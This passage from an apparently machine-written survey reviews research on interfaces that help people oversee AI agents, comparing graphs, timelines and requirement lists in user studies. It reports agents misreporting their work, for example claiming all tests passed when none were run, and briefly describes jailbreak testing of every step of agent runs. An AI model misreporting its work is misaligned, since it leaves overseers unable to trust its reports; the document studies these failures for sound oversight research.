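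A skipped step is harder to see than a repeated one, because it has no node. Liu and colleagues make it visible by reducing each run to a sequence of letters, with L for locating the fault, P for patching and V for validation. When two agents attempted the same fault, one agent's sequence was LPLPV and the other's was LP. The second agent submitted its patch without running a test, and the patch happened to be correct. We can detect the omission because the agent's instructions called for L, P and V in that order. In the supplier case, a company would similarly have to specify that the assistant must compare the two account numbers before it pays, because without that rule a graph of the September run looks complete.

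The same analysis can run while the agent is still working. Liu and colleagues built a monitor that warns an agent when it seems stuck and blocks submissions that skip validation. On 86 attempts that had repeatedly gone badly, it raised the rate of successful repairs by 11.9 per cent on average. This is evidence that the graph contains useful information, though no person looked at a drawing of it in the test.

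### Timelines, trees and component graphs

The action graph is one of several ways to draw a run, and each suits different questions.

| View | What the arrangement means | A question it suits | What it tends to hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline | Position shows time | Did the lookup finish before the payment? | Which earlier result a step used |
| Tree | Branches show alternatives | Which plans did the assistant set aside? | Steps that drew on several inputs |
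| Action graph | Edges show order or data flow | Where did the assistant repeat itself? | Different outcomes inside one merged node |
| Component graph | Edges connect parts of the system | Which tools and memories could the assistant reach? | Order and number of uses |

A tree works well for showing abandoned plans. *Atlas* draws the directions an agent pursued, deferred or ruled out, along with the agent's reasons, so the unsent email could appear as its own branch. A tree works less well for the payment, because each node in an ordinary tree has only one parent, and the payment depended on the invoice, the note and possibly the register.

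*MyAG* (Zhang, 2026) separates three graphs that other tools often combine. The component graph lists the available parts and which can reach which, the workflow graph shows how they may run, and the search graph records what ran, including alternatives the agent explored. Zhang compares them to a program's variable declarations, its logic and its state during execution. Component graphs are the easiest to misread. An edge from the assistant to the register means only that the assistant can use the register, but a manager who read it as a record of use would think the assistant had checked the register in every run.

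AgentSeer shows an action graph and a component graph in separate panels. When a reviewer clicks an action, the interface highlights the agents, tools and memory stores connected to it. In the supplier case, clicking the payment could lead the manager to the long-term memory, which a plain list of tool calls might not include.

AgentSeer and AgentGraph also use their graphs to choose where to test a system. AgentSeer adds a jailbreak (text designed to make a model ignore its safety rules) to every action in a run, including tool calls and memory retrievals. It then repeats each action and counts severely unsafe responses. Testing only the user's first message would miss a weakness that appears partway through the run. AgentGraph tries jailbreaks on individual relations. It also changes details such as a person's gender or race to see whether the response changes, and another module estimates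 which components caused the differences.

The manager could use the same approach to repeat the payment decision without the stored note. But AgentGraph runs its tests on prompts it reconstructs from the trace. If a reconstruction omitted the register's answer, the manager would learn little about the original decision from repeating it. Neither AgentGraph nor AgentSeer includes a user study, so their value to human reviewers is untested.

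### What the user studies measured

Other researchers have tested their interfaces on people, and most measured how fast participants could look something up. Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGUI*, asked eight participants 14 or 15 questions about each of two agent runs. Each person saw one run in AgentGUI and the other in an existing dashboard with the same categories of information, and half started with AgentGUI. They took 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard (p = 0.023). Accuracy was 93 per cent with AgentGUI and 80 per cent with the dashboard (p = 0.031), although one score of 50 per cent pulled the dashboard's average down.

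The clearest gain was on questions about how the agent had spent its time, which participants answered 59 seconds faster (p = 0.008). If the test was two-sided, this is the lowest p-value possible with eight participants, and it means that all eight were faster. AgentGUI presents runs as activity feeds and timelines, so the result is evidence for good organisation, not for node-link diagrams. The questions also came with guidance on where to look, which a reviewer of a real run would not have.

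Jyu and colleagues tested a node-link diagram called Graphectory Viewer. Five participants searched sets of 25 runs, first with a command-line viewer and then with the graph, and had ten minutes for five tasks each time. Together they gave 2 correct answers out of 25 with the command line and 21 with the graph. Practice may explain some of the difference, because everyone used the graph second, after doing the same tasks with the command line. The tasks also suited the graph unusually well. Participants had to find, for example, a run that repeated a command at least 20 times and a run with a thought longer than 700 characters. The viewer draws repeated commands as shared nodes and uses larger arrowheads for longer thoughts. A short script could answer most of these questions. Jyu and colleagues acknowledge the fixed order, the small sample and the choice of tasks as limitations.

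The length of an agent's reasoning is also a doubtful guide to which steps matter. In the same collection of runs, Jyu and colleagues found long reasoning before trivial actions and brief reasoning before complicated commands. A large arrowhead may therefore draw attention to an unimportant step.

Expert ratings are weaker evidence than task scores, and those in *Graph of Trace* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) need particular care. Five experts used a live graph of a scientific agent's work in seven cases. They rated the interface 4.29 out of 5 for usability, against 2.51 for working from raw dialogues, logs and code. They also rated it 4.43 for interpretability, but there is no comparable rating for working without the graph.

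One of the scores behind the 2.51 is 0.8, although the scale starts at 1. Each score is exactly 40, 60 or 80 per cent of the usability score for the same case, and the printed questionnaire has no question about working without the graph. The researchers may have calculated these comparison scores as fractions of the graph's own scores, which would guarantee that the graph scored higher.

The same experts checked the graph itself and judged 120 of 125 edges correct. This is encouraging, but Gao and colleagues describe errors that matter to a reviewer. A second AI system, the monitor, builds the graph from subtasks that the working agent reports. The monitor sometimes attached a new line of work to the end of the previous one, which made independent experiments look sequential. It also left some experiments unconnected to the final report. If the 125 includes only edges that the monitor drew,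 missing edges did not lower the score. The program also forbids cycles, so repeated actions cannot appear as a loop, and the retries in the September run would form a chain.

*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing oversight with VibeTrace, an interface for coding agents. It draws each stage of a run as a small flow diagram in which a node's size shows how long it took and red marks a failure. Twenty participants answered ten multiple-choice questions, half with these diagrams and half with the agent's ordinary log. Accuracy was 95 per cent with the diagrams and 76 per cent with the log, and the average time per question fell from 99.7 to 44.0 seconds. Some questions asked where an error had occurred or what had caused it. This is more demanding than finding a long thought, but participants knew from the question that there was an error to find.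 The study also doesn't separate the effect of the diagram from that of the red marking, which could also be added to a log.

VibeTrace lets users correct a run as well as read it. A user can select an earlier step, fork the run there and give the agent new instructions. The agent keeps the work it did before the fork, and the abandoned branch stays on screen in grey. In a separate study with eight expert users, one participant asked for a web application that suggests meals, and the agent chose colours and a style he didn't want. He forked the run just before the agent began to build, told it to settle the design with him first, and got a version that suited him better.

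The graph helped him find the right place to intervene, but he had detected the divergence by looking at the finished application. Forking also suits work whose effects stay in files. Returning to step 9 of the September run would let the assistant choose again, but it wouldn't return the money that had already left the company's account.

Another participant in the expert study found three errors because their nodes were red. In the September run, only the two timeouts would be red, because the payment tool worked correctly and sent the money to the account it was given. Yan and colleagues also observed that participants typically started from the conversation with the agent, looked for the part of the diagram that answered a particular question, and then opened the details, rather than following the whole run. The manager would be unlikely to open the payment node without a reason to doubt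 the payment.

A tool can also help people find faults in a run without much improving their understanding of it. In *AgentStepper*, Hutter and Pradel (2026) gave twelve participants a comprehension task and two debugging tasks. Some worked with raw logs and a tool of their choice. Others used a debugger that displays the run as two parallel conversations, one between the agent program and the model and one between the program and its tools. Comprehension scores were almost the same, at 64 per cent with logs and 67 with the debugger, but success at identifying bugs rose from 17 to 60 per cent. Part of this gain may come from the debugger's controls for pausing a run and editing its prompts. The debugger contains no node-link diagram, so a graph is not the only way to make faults easier to find. The result also makes comprehension questions a doubtful substitute for a test of error detection.

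Even here, participants knew they were looking for bugs. A reviewer of an ordinary run doesn't know whether anything is wrong, and none of these studies measured how often people notice a divergence they haven't been told to expect. Studies of Magentic-UI, an interface for web agents, bear on the related task of judging whether a finished run is correct.

The design of *Atlas* addresses this problem most directly. *Atlas* argues that follow-up questions to an agent work when researchers know what they want to retrieve, but that reviewing a long run also means discovering what deserves attention. In its example, an agent works overnight on a question about AI reasoning, narrows six families of models to two, and adopts a scoring rule that throws out partially correct answers. Neither choice is an error that a program would flag, but either could change the conclusion. In a study with 14 researchers,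 participants reported that *Atlas* made the agent's decisions clearer than a standard workspace did, with less effort, although both gave access to the full transcript. These self-reports don't establish whether anyone would have caught the scoring rule.

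## Judging whether a finished run is correct

People who delegate a task to an agent often do something else while it works, then come back and decide whether to accept the result. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found at least four forms of oversight: setting controls in advance, planning with the agent, watching it live and reviewing its work afterward. A display that makes a finished run much easier to follow may not help reviewers spot a wrong answer.

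*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of this problem using Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and runs code. Magentic-UI's standard display shows the plan, every action, summaries of groups of actions, screenshots and a final answer. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

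### Errors that got past the standard display

In the opening study, participants ran three tasks at once. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and try again, so the results reflect both the person's work and the agent's. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit a technical fault, participants got 1 of 9 wrong when adding a Hawaiian pizza to an online cart, 5 of 10 when listing a website's tuna appetisers, and 10 of 12 when working out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

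Most of the errors were small. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items added to the cart and the participant believed it, but the browser had added only two. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated one. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them got the right price. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed this, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the time.

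Every participant in this study used the same display, so the figures don't distinguish the effect of the display from that of task difficulty. But participants complained that the text and screenshots were long and repetitive. Some also had doubts and chose not to pursue them, including one who saw that the agent wasn't on the aquarium's official website and trusted the answer anyway.

### Flowchart, citations or requirements

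The researchers then designed three shorter displays. The flowchart showed the main actions as nodes and their order as edges. The citation view gave a short justification of the answer, with underlined phrases that opened screenshots. The specification view listed the requirements for a correct answer, ticked those the agent had met, and set out the agent's assumptions, but showed little of the process. The researchers prepared all three by hand, and participants could always open the full trace.

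Each participant reviewed three finished runs with each design, and two of the three answers were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the percentages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report.

| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements of wrong answers | 9 of 23 (39%) | 12 of 23 (52%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| Correct judgements of right answers | 11 of 12 (92%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 12 of 12 (100%) |
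| Average time per answer | 391 s | 390 s | 525 s |
| Average preference rank (1 is best of 4) | 2.75 | 2.17 | 2.08 |

The flowchart had the lowest error-finding rate and was the least popular of the new designs, although the standard display was less popular still, with a rank of 3.00. When eight of the participants ranked the displays by how well they would support checking, the standard display came first, at 2.00, and the flowchart last, at 3.25.

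The specification view led the flowchart by only six judgements on wrong answers, and each design had its own tasks, so the flowchart's may have been harder. With the flowchart, people checked a list of family hikes in Yellowstone and a link to a version of the dog genome. With the specification view, they checked two lists of gyms. The scoring also differed, because replying that there was too little information to decide counted as correct for both wrong answers in the citation view but for only one in each of the other views. People also spent over two minutes longer per answer with the specification view, so extra effort may explain part of its lead.

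### How a reasonable process hides a wrong answer

The participants' reasons are more informative than the scores. Six participants accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical", and another wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves. But an agent can follow a sensible plan and still execute a step badly, and a flowchart may not reveal the error because it mostly shows the plan.

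The aquarium task illustrates this, here with invented prices. Suppose a day ticket costs $40 for an adult and $30 for a five-year-old, a two-year-old gets in free, and a pass for the whole family costs $250. The agent can't find the price for the five-year-old and uses half the adult price. A flowchart of its run might look like this:

```
open aquarium site → read ticket prices → read pass price
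    → add up four visits → subtract pass price → "You save $150"
```

Most people would do the task in the same way, and nothing in the chart looks wrong. A table of requirements for the same run gives a different impression:

| Requirement | What the run contains | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Day price for two adults | Ticket page: $40 each | Met |
| Day price for a five-year-old | No price found; the agent used $20 | Unknown |
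| Day price for a two-year-old | Ticket page: free | Met |
| Price of a pass for all four people | Membership page: $250 | Met |
| Total for four visits | 4 × $100 = $400 | Arithmetic correct |

The second row sends the reviewer to the ticket page, where the price is $30. Four visits therefore cost $440, and the family saves $190. The flowchart has a node for each thing the agent did but none for the price it failed to find. One participant preferred the specification view because it showed what the agent could not find.

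The table reveals the error only if its statuses are right. In their studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues marked a requirement as met whenever the trace recorded it as met, even if the trace was wrong. If the agent had written "found child price, $20", the second row would also have had a tick.

Agents' own accounts of their work are a poor basis for such ticks. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' final messages with the logs of their actions in 5,851 programming sessions. On average, a message mentioned about one action in eleven. The typical session had 59 actions, so messages have to be brief, but some also included results that the log didn't support. In one session, the agent reported that all tests had passed, though it had never run a test.

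Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that the further an agent strayed from its plan, the more its final message resembled the plan rather than the log. Part of this correlation is built into their measures. If the log contains every planned step in the planned order, any sequence of steps the message shares with the plan is also in the log, so the message cannot resemble the plan more closely than it resembles the log. Still, an interface that draws its flowchart from the agent's account may show a neater run than the one that took place.

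### Checking the wrong thing

Reviewers who accept a wrong answer have often checked part of the run. In the last Magentic-UI study, nine of the twelve participants checked calculations, but participants often missed an error elsewhere in the run. In the aquarium example, the arithmetic is correct, so checking it would reassure reviewers.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced a silent defect, a fault that the supplied tests didn't detect. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects and missed the other 43. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

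In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did at least one check beyond the compulsory tests, but in 23 the checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. One faulty program was supposed to subtract refunds from a bill but ignored them. A test with a cancelled charge was relevant to the task but couldn't reveal this fault. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have revealed it, because the total should have been zero.

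Participants produced the right evidence in 35 cases but failed to recognise the defect in five of them. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that interfaces should highlight untested requirements, which is close to a specification view. They didn't test this, so their study is better evidence that people miss defects than that highlighting would help.

### Faster and more confident, but no better at finding errors

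For their last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification view with the full trace. Each requirement was marked as met (green tick), unknown (yellow question mark) or contradicted (red cross). Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the reader to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with a close copy of the standard display. Half of the answers were wrong. The researchers balanced the order of the displays and their pairing with tasks, which makes this a much fairer comparison than the one between the three designs.

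The researchers report effects as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations:

$$g = J \times \frac{\text{average with new interface} - \text{average with standard display}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

*J* is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. When participants correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took 41 seconds less with the new interface. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds, so the difference is 0.67 standard deviations, which the correction reduces to 0.65. The effect size is negative because the time fell.

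| Measure | Standard | New | *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, all answers | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time, all answers | 232.9 s | 221.3 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time, wrong answers caught | 270.8 s | 229.6 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence (1–7), wrong answers missed | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |
| Confidence (1–7), right answers accepted | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 | −0.84 to 0.35 |

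If the times follow a bell curve, an effect of −0.65 means that a randomly chosen catch with the new interface would be faster than one with the standard display about two times in three. The effect on accuracy, 0.18, means 37 correct judgements out of 48 instead of 35. The published averages and standard deviations imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that they wrongly rejected two right answers with the standard display and none with the new one. The gain in accuracy therefore came from accepting more right answers, not from finding more errors.

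The change in confidence is the most worrying result. With the standard display, people who accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less confident than people who accepted a right one (3.64 against 5.05), so low confidence was a useful warning. With the new interface, the two averages were almost equal (4.82 and 4.71), so low confidence no longer signalled a wrong answer. Asking reviewers to pass on only the cases they felt unsure about would therefore have lost most of its benefit.

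All these estimates are imprecise. The interval for time includes zero, and the interval for confidence barely excludes it. The confidence figure rests on 11 missed errors per display, and the calculation treats them as independent, although some participants must have contributed more than one.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the conspicuous green ticks, even incorrect ones, raised participants' confidence. They also note that participants could use a browser and that many redid the task themselves, which may have evened out accuracy between the displays. Several said they wouldn't redo the task in everyday use, so the accuracy measured with either display may not hold there.

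### Fewer bad actions or better corrections

An oversight method can also improve results without making people much better at catching mistakes. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four strategies with 48 participants on live websites. The strategies differed in how they divided work between person and agent and in how closely they involved the person. The choice of strategy affected how often people encountered problematic actions more reliably than it affected their ability to correct those actions once visible. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but people's success at intervening didn't improve as much.

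Suppose that people catch half of the mistakes an agent makes, and that reviewing its plan first prevents 10 of its 20 mistakes. The number of uncaught mistakes falls from 10 to 5, although people are no better at noticing them. The prevention is valuable, but someone who looked only at the final count might wrongly credit the display with helping people notice errors. A stop button doesn't help people recognise when a risky moment needs their judgement, and Chen and colleagues found in interviews and comments that intervention depended partly on whether people could recognise this.

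Their participants supervised agents at work, whereas the Magentic-UI reviewers judged finished runs, so the results aren't directly comparable. In both settings, though, people could have the relevant material in front of them and still not act on it.

### Why reviewers still need the process

Removing the process from the display can also make a run harder to follow. Participants in the comparison of three designs opened the original trace eight times with the specification view, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citation view. One said of the specification view that the "context is very torn apart". Another explained that an early error makes everything after it suspect, which is hard to see when a summary reorders the steps.

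Some errors are also easiest to see in the agent's process. In the Yellowstone task, the agent had to find hikes that at least three people with children had recommended. One participant rejected the answer because the agent's flow of decisions had no step for checking whether a reviewer had a child. In the later study, all twelve participants used the text trace at some point, even though the new interface also gave them a list of requirements.

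An interface can show reviewers selected parts of the agent's process instead of a full trace or a flowchart. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 runs by web agents in *HANSEL* and judged that only about a quarter of the steps were needed to verify the answer. Their system picks out the web pages that contain those steps and reopens them with the agent's search terms and filters in place. In one run, the agent searched for flats in Highland Park instead of Detroit. A reviewer could see the wrong location highlighted on the page and correct it there.

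Fourteen participants used this system and an ordinary chat interface with source links. Trials that ended in a correct answer took an average of 130 seconds with the evidence pages and 168 with the links. Participants submitted correct answers in 46 of 56 trials with the pages and 42 of 56 with the links, so here too the gain in speed was clearer than the gain in accuracy. The system missed about one in seven of the pages that human annotators considered necessary. It also leaves out abandoned searches by design, although several Magentic-UI participants wanted to know about paths the agent hadn't taken.

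### What to put first on the screen

The design that best fits these results opens with the requirements and the agent's assumptions, links each one to its evidence, and keeps the sequence of steps a click away. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) similarly recommends organising a run around the user's "mandate", meaning their expectations for how the agent should do the task, instead of around raw actions. It bases this recommendation on users' accounts of failures.

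A correct September payment to the timber merchant would require, among other things, that the account paid match the current entry in the supplier register. The program that fills in the table should compare the two account numbers itself instead of relying on the assistant's report, and mark the row as unknown if it can't compare them.

Reviewers also need to be able to change the list, because their standards shift as they see results. One Magentic-UI participant, noticing that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes, decided that this was probably good enough. Assumptions can also vary for reasons unrelated to the user. The agent consistently treated the family as Washington residents at the Seattle Children's Museum, where one page listed all the prices, but as non-residents at the aquarium, where claiming residency meant ticking a box.

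The evidence for putting requirements first is thin. The only direct comparison with a flowchart had twelve participants and gave each design different tasks. The better-controlled study compared requirements plus a trace with a trace alone, and the requirements didn't help people find more wrong answers. The researchers had worked out the requirements, assumptions and highlights by hand, so the time saved may come from this extra information and not from its arrangement. The flowchart result concerns graphs of an agent's actions, and drawings of a model's written reasoning, such as those in the Graphionale and iGraph experiments, need separate evidence. Teams can reasonably avoid using a flowchart as the only view of a finished run and try a list of requirements to save time, but they shouldn't drop their other checks just because reviewers say they feel more confident.

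## Checking a model's stated reasoning as a graph

The displays in the Magentic-UI studies organised an agent's actions and evidence. A reviewer may also want to check the agent's stated reasoning, which can be a hundred sentences or longer. Several research groups have built programs that turn this text into a graph, hoping to make bad steps easier to find. In the most careful experiment so far, one such graph helped people with word puzzles but hindered them with picture puzzles.

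### From paragraphs to an argument map

An argument map is a diagram in which boxes hold statements and arrows show which statements support or oppose others. Teachers and organisers of public deliberation have long drawn these maps by hand. *GRAPHIONALE* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that produces them with the language model GPT-5.4.

The model first splits the reasoning into single-claim statements. For example, "A, so B, therefore C" becomes three boxes. It labels each statement as a premise, a sub-conclusion or the conclusion, and connects them with support and objection edges. Finally, it shortens the text in each box.

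Suppose the assistant in the supplier case had written this rationale: "The saved note gives account 4417. The merchant sent that number itself, so the note is reliable. The merchant is in the supplier register. 4417 is therefore the registered account." The map would look like this:

```
P1  The saved note gives 4417.              (premise)
P2  The merchant sent that number.          (premise)
P3  The merchant is in the register.        (premise)
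S1  The note is reliable.                   (sub-conclusion)
C   4417 is the registered account.         (conclusion)

P2 ── support ──→ S1
P1 ── support ──→ C
S1 ── support ──→ C
P3 ── support ──→ C
```

The arrow from P3 to C is the weak one, because a merchant can be in the register with a different number. The word "therefore" makes this gap easy to miss in the paragraph, but a reader who checks the map one arrow at a time has to ask whether P3 supports C. However, the map contains only what the rationale mentions. The register's result, 9032, would be the strongest objection to C, but it has no box because the assistant never wrote it down.

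The shortening step came from a design study in which ten people tried an early version with full sentences in the boxes. One complained, "I still had to read a lot of text." Another suggested three or four layers with three to five boxes in each. The finished system tries to reduce each statement to a subject, a relation and an object, such as "choices 0, 3, 7 / eliminated by / size mismatch", and shows the full sentence when the reader hovers over the box. Two coders checked 180 of these maps and found no case where the short and full versions disagreed. Shortening could still remove a detail that matters to some readers. For example, if a full sentence also gave a note's date, "Note / gives / 4417" would be accurate but would leave the date out.

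People often solve multiple-choice problems by elimination, so Graphionale draws an objection edge from the evidence to each rejected option and another from that option to the conclusion. A correct answer can therefore have several objection edges pointing at it, all from options that the evidence has ruled out. A reader who judged the answer by counting those edges would mistake it for a weak one.

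### Editing the reasoning in Hippo

*Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Hippo, a prototype that draws a model's reasoning as a tree of topics. The model is DeepSeek-R1, which writes at length before it answers. If someone asks where to travel in the spring, one branch may cover beach destinations, with Cancun and Miami beneath it. A line means that one passage falls under the topic of another, as in a table of contents, not that one supports the other, as in an argument map.

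Hippo's main purpose is to let people change the reasoning. It builds the tree one node at a time, and where the model has guessed something about the user, such as a travel budget, it pauses and prompts the user for the real answer. Users can also add, edit, delete or regenerate nodes. Hippo then sends the edited reasoning back to DeepSeek-R1, which writes a new response from it.

Sixteen people used Hippo for one everyday ethical dilemma and an editable plain-text version for another. One dilemma was whether to intervene in the finances of parents whose memory is failing. On seven-point scales, participants rated Hippo higher for control over the reasoning (5.75 against 4.19, p = 0.003), making sense of it (6.44 against 5.19, p = 0.004) and awareness of its assumptions (6.25 against 4.69, p = 0.012). They also felt more confident about their decision with Hippo (6.06 against 5.06, p = 0.049).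 Their satisfaction with the response and their caution in reading it did not differ significantly between the two.

Neither dilemma has a correct answer, so these ratings can't show whether anyone made better decisions. The rise in confidence isn't clearly a benefit by itself, because a new display in the Magentic-UI studies made people more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. Seven people said that working through the tree made them more careful with the final response, and seven said it made them less careful.

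The tree may not have produced the higher ratings, either. Only Hippo paused to prompt participants with questions, and they rarely edited a node unprompted. With the text version, only four participants added their own experiences or opinions, and one said they could edit but didn't know where to start. Questions placed at the right points in ordinary text might have had much the same effect.

### Following an error through ReasonDiag

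Errors in long reasoning tend to spread, because later steps build on earlier ones. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, a program for tracing how they spread. It treats each sentence as a step and uses a language model to label the step's role, such as planning, recalling a fact, computing, expressing uncertainty or giving the answer. It sets aside steps that contain nothing to check, such as "Let us consider this approach". For each remaining step, it uses the model to pick out the earlier steps that served as premises.

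Two separate checks follow. One searches the web for evidence on each claim to find factual errors. The other translates the premises and the conclusion into formal logic and passes them to Z3, a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. In Chen and colleagues' example, a model calculates how many years separate the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope from 2025. It gives the launch year as 1992 and computes 2025 − 1992. The logical check finds no error because the subtraction follows from the premise, but the factual check should catch the wrong date, since the telescope was launched in 1990.

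The interface places all the steps along a horizontal line. Red arcs run forward from a faulty step to the steps that depend on it, and grey arcs run backward from expressions of doubt to what they refer to. A second view groups the steps into sections and outlines in red any step with a faulty premise, even if the step itself is sound. A third view shows the original text.

One participant, a mathematics student with little knowledge of AI, used these views on a 97-step calculation. She saw from the outline on the final answer that an earlier error had affected it, and followed the red path back to a subtraction where the model had borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing it. Another participant examined reasoning about a baseball statistic. The model had introduced a number with phrases such as "I'm not sure", then several steps later used it as an established fact, with no new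 evidence. Links between premises make this kind of change visible because they connect the confident statement to the doubtful one it came from.

Both examples depend on the program flagging the right steps, and most of its flags are wrong. Chen and colleagues tested it on 13 reasoning traces with 1,171 checkable sentences. On average it found 80 per cent of the errors, but only 31 per cent of the sentences it flagged contained one. At those rates, it would flag about 52 sentences in a trace with 20 errors, correctly flagging 16 and missing four. GPT-5, given a simple instruction, found fewer of the errors (66 per cent), but somewhat more of its flags were correct (43 per cent).

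The graph makes some of this worse, because when the program wrongly flags an early step, it tends to flag the steps that build on it too. Chen and colleagues attribute 44 per cent of the false alarms to this. In two of the 13 cases, the program found every real error, but more than nine in ten of its flags were false. Chen and colleagues accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer missed errors, because a missed error sends the reader back to the full text, while a false alarm requires only a check. They also note that tracing a cluster of flags back to the first one lets the reader dismiss many at once. That works if the reader is willing to overrule the first flag, but to a reader who trusts it, the later flags will seem to confirm the problem.

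Sixteen people rated ReasonDiag after using it on two problems. They gave it 6.25 out of 7 for locating faulty steps and 5.44 for how clearly the overview showed errors spreading. One participant said that when a step influenced many others, "it becomes impossible to tell which node connects to which". The study is evidence that people like the tool and can use it. Chen and colleagues also conclude that it works better than reading plain text, but they did not include a plain-text condition or report how many errors people found.

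### Planted errors in school mathematics

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports a proper comparison with text. It analyses results from 125 undergraduates, each of whom checked ten worked solutions to grade-school maths problems. One solution was correct, and each of the others had a different type of planted error, such as a miscalculation, a missing step, an invented fact or a faulty unit conversion. Participants decided whether each solution was right and, if they thought it wrong, named the faulty step.

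Everyone saw the solutions in one of four formats: ordinary text, interactive text, pseudo-code or iGraph, a node-link diagram. In iGraph, the nodes are quantities and the edges are the operations that connect them. One of the problems concerns a bathroom with 10 six-inch tiles along its width and 20 along its length, and asks for the area in square feet. With an invented conversion error, the graph might look like this:

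```
10 tiles × 6 in → 60 in  ── ÷ 10 ──→  6 ft ─┐

├─ × ──→ 60 sq ft
20 tiles × 6 in → 120 in ── ÷ 12 ──→ 10 ft ─┘
```

In the graph, the two conversions appear one above the other and divide by different numbers. In text, they might be several sentences apart. The width should be 5 feet and the area 50 square feet.

| | Text | Interactive text | Pseudo-code | iGraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions judged correctly | 73.5% | 80.6% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
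| Faulty step located | 66.1% | 79.3% | 80.1% | 85.2% |
| Average time per solution | 64.7 s | 59.5 s | 60.1 s | 57.9 s |

iGraph came first on every measure, and its leads over plain text in judging solutions (p = 0.003) and locating errors (p < 0.001) are statistically significant. The differences in time are not. Seven seconds is little when individual times vary with a standard deviation of about 40.

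Interactive text has no node-link diagram, yet it accounts for 7.1 of iGraph's 12.1-point lead in judging solutions and 13.2 of its 19.1-point lead in locating errors. It shares iGraph's other features: the problem stays on screen beside the solution, a summary lists the key quantities, each quantity keeps its own colour throughout, and buttons reveal one step at a time. The three interactive formats did not differ significantly in how well people judged the solutions. Zhou and colleagues' study is therefore good evidence that some combination of colour, summaries and step controls helps. The graph may add a few more points, but the study was too small to tell.

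The mix of problems also limits what the first row of the table can show. Nine in ten solutions were wrong, so someone who pressed "incorrect" every time would have scored 90 per cent, which is higher than the average for any format. A display that only made people suspicious would look like an improvement. Locating the faulty step is a better test, since suspicion alone doesn't reveal where the error is. Each person saw only one correct solution, so the study provides almost no evidence about under-trust. Zhou and colleagues chose this mix so that each participant could see all nine types of error without getting tired.

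The paper reports the same overall test result, H(3) = 13.12 with p = 0.004, for judging solutions, locating errors and time. Three different sets of measurements would hardly ever produce identical values, so at least two of these results are probably copying mistakes. The figures for comparisons between pairs of formats do differ, as they should.

### One argument, as text and as a graph

Testing Larkin and Simon's argument requires comparing two displays with the same information, and the experiment with Graphionale comes closest to this. Wang and colleagues generated an argument map for each question, then had the model write the same map as text, with headings and bullet points like an ordinary chatbot reply. Both versions contain the same facts. The match isn't perfect, because the graph shows short labels until the reader hovers over a box, and readers can expand or collapse its branches.

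The 204 participants each worked with one format and one type of puzzle. The verbal puzzles included working out when someone could have visited a park from a list of what they did at other times, and working out the order of seven objects. In the visual puzzles, participants chose the missing shape that completed a pattern in a grid. For each of 15 questions, participants gave their own answer, read a rationale and then gave a final answer. Ten rationales supported the correct answer and five supported a wrong one.

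The table shows how much each outcome changed, in percentage points, when people had the graph instead of the text. Over-trust means mistakenly following the rationale, and under-trust means mistakenly rejecting it. Appropriate trust is the share of all cases with neither mistake. Error correction means rejecting a wrong answer and finding the right one.

| | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
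| Over-trust | −14.4 | about +11 |
| Under-trust | about +3 | +18.6 |
| Appropriate trust | about +3 | −16.5 |
| Error correction | +12.7 | −23.3 |

The three entries marked "about" are derived from the study's regression coefficients. Wang and colleagues report the other entries as significant, but not these three. The contrast between verbal and visual puzzles is significant on all four measures.

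On verbal puzzles, the graph made people less likely to follow a bad argument, as its designers hoped. The effect was larger on hard questions, where over-trust fell by 19.9 points and error correction rose by 18.2. Each participant saw four hard questions with a wrong rationale, so a 19.9-point drop means the average person followed about 0.8 fewer of them. Wang and colleagues found no such benefit on easy questions, but each person saw only one easy question with a wrong rationale, so this is weak evidence that the graph doesn't help there.

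Appropriate trust on verbal puzzles rose by much less, because two-thirds of the rationales were for correct answers and the graph didn't help people with those. A reviewer who mostly sees correct work will therefore benefit less overall than you would expect from the figure for over-trust. But if a single missed error would do serious harm, the reduction in over-trust may still be worth having.

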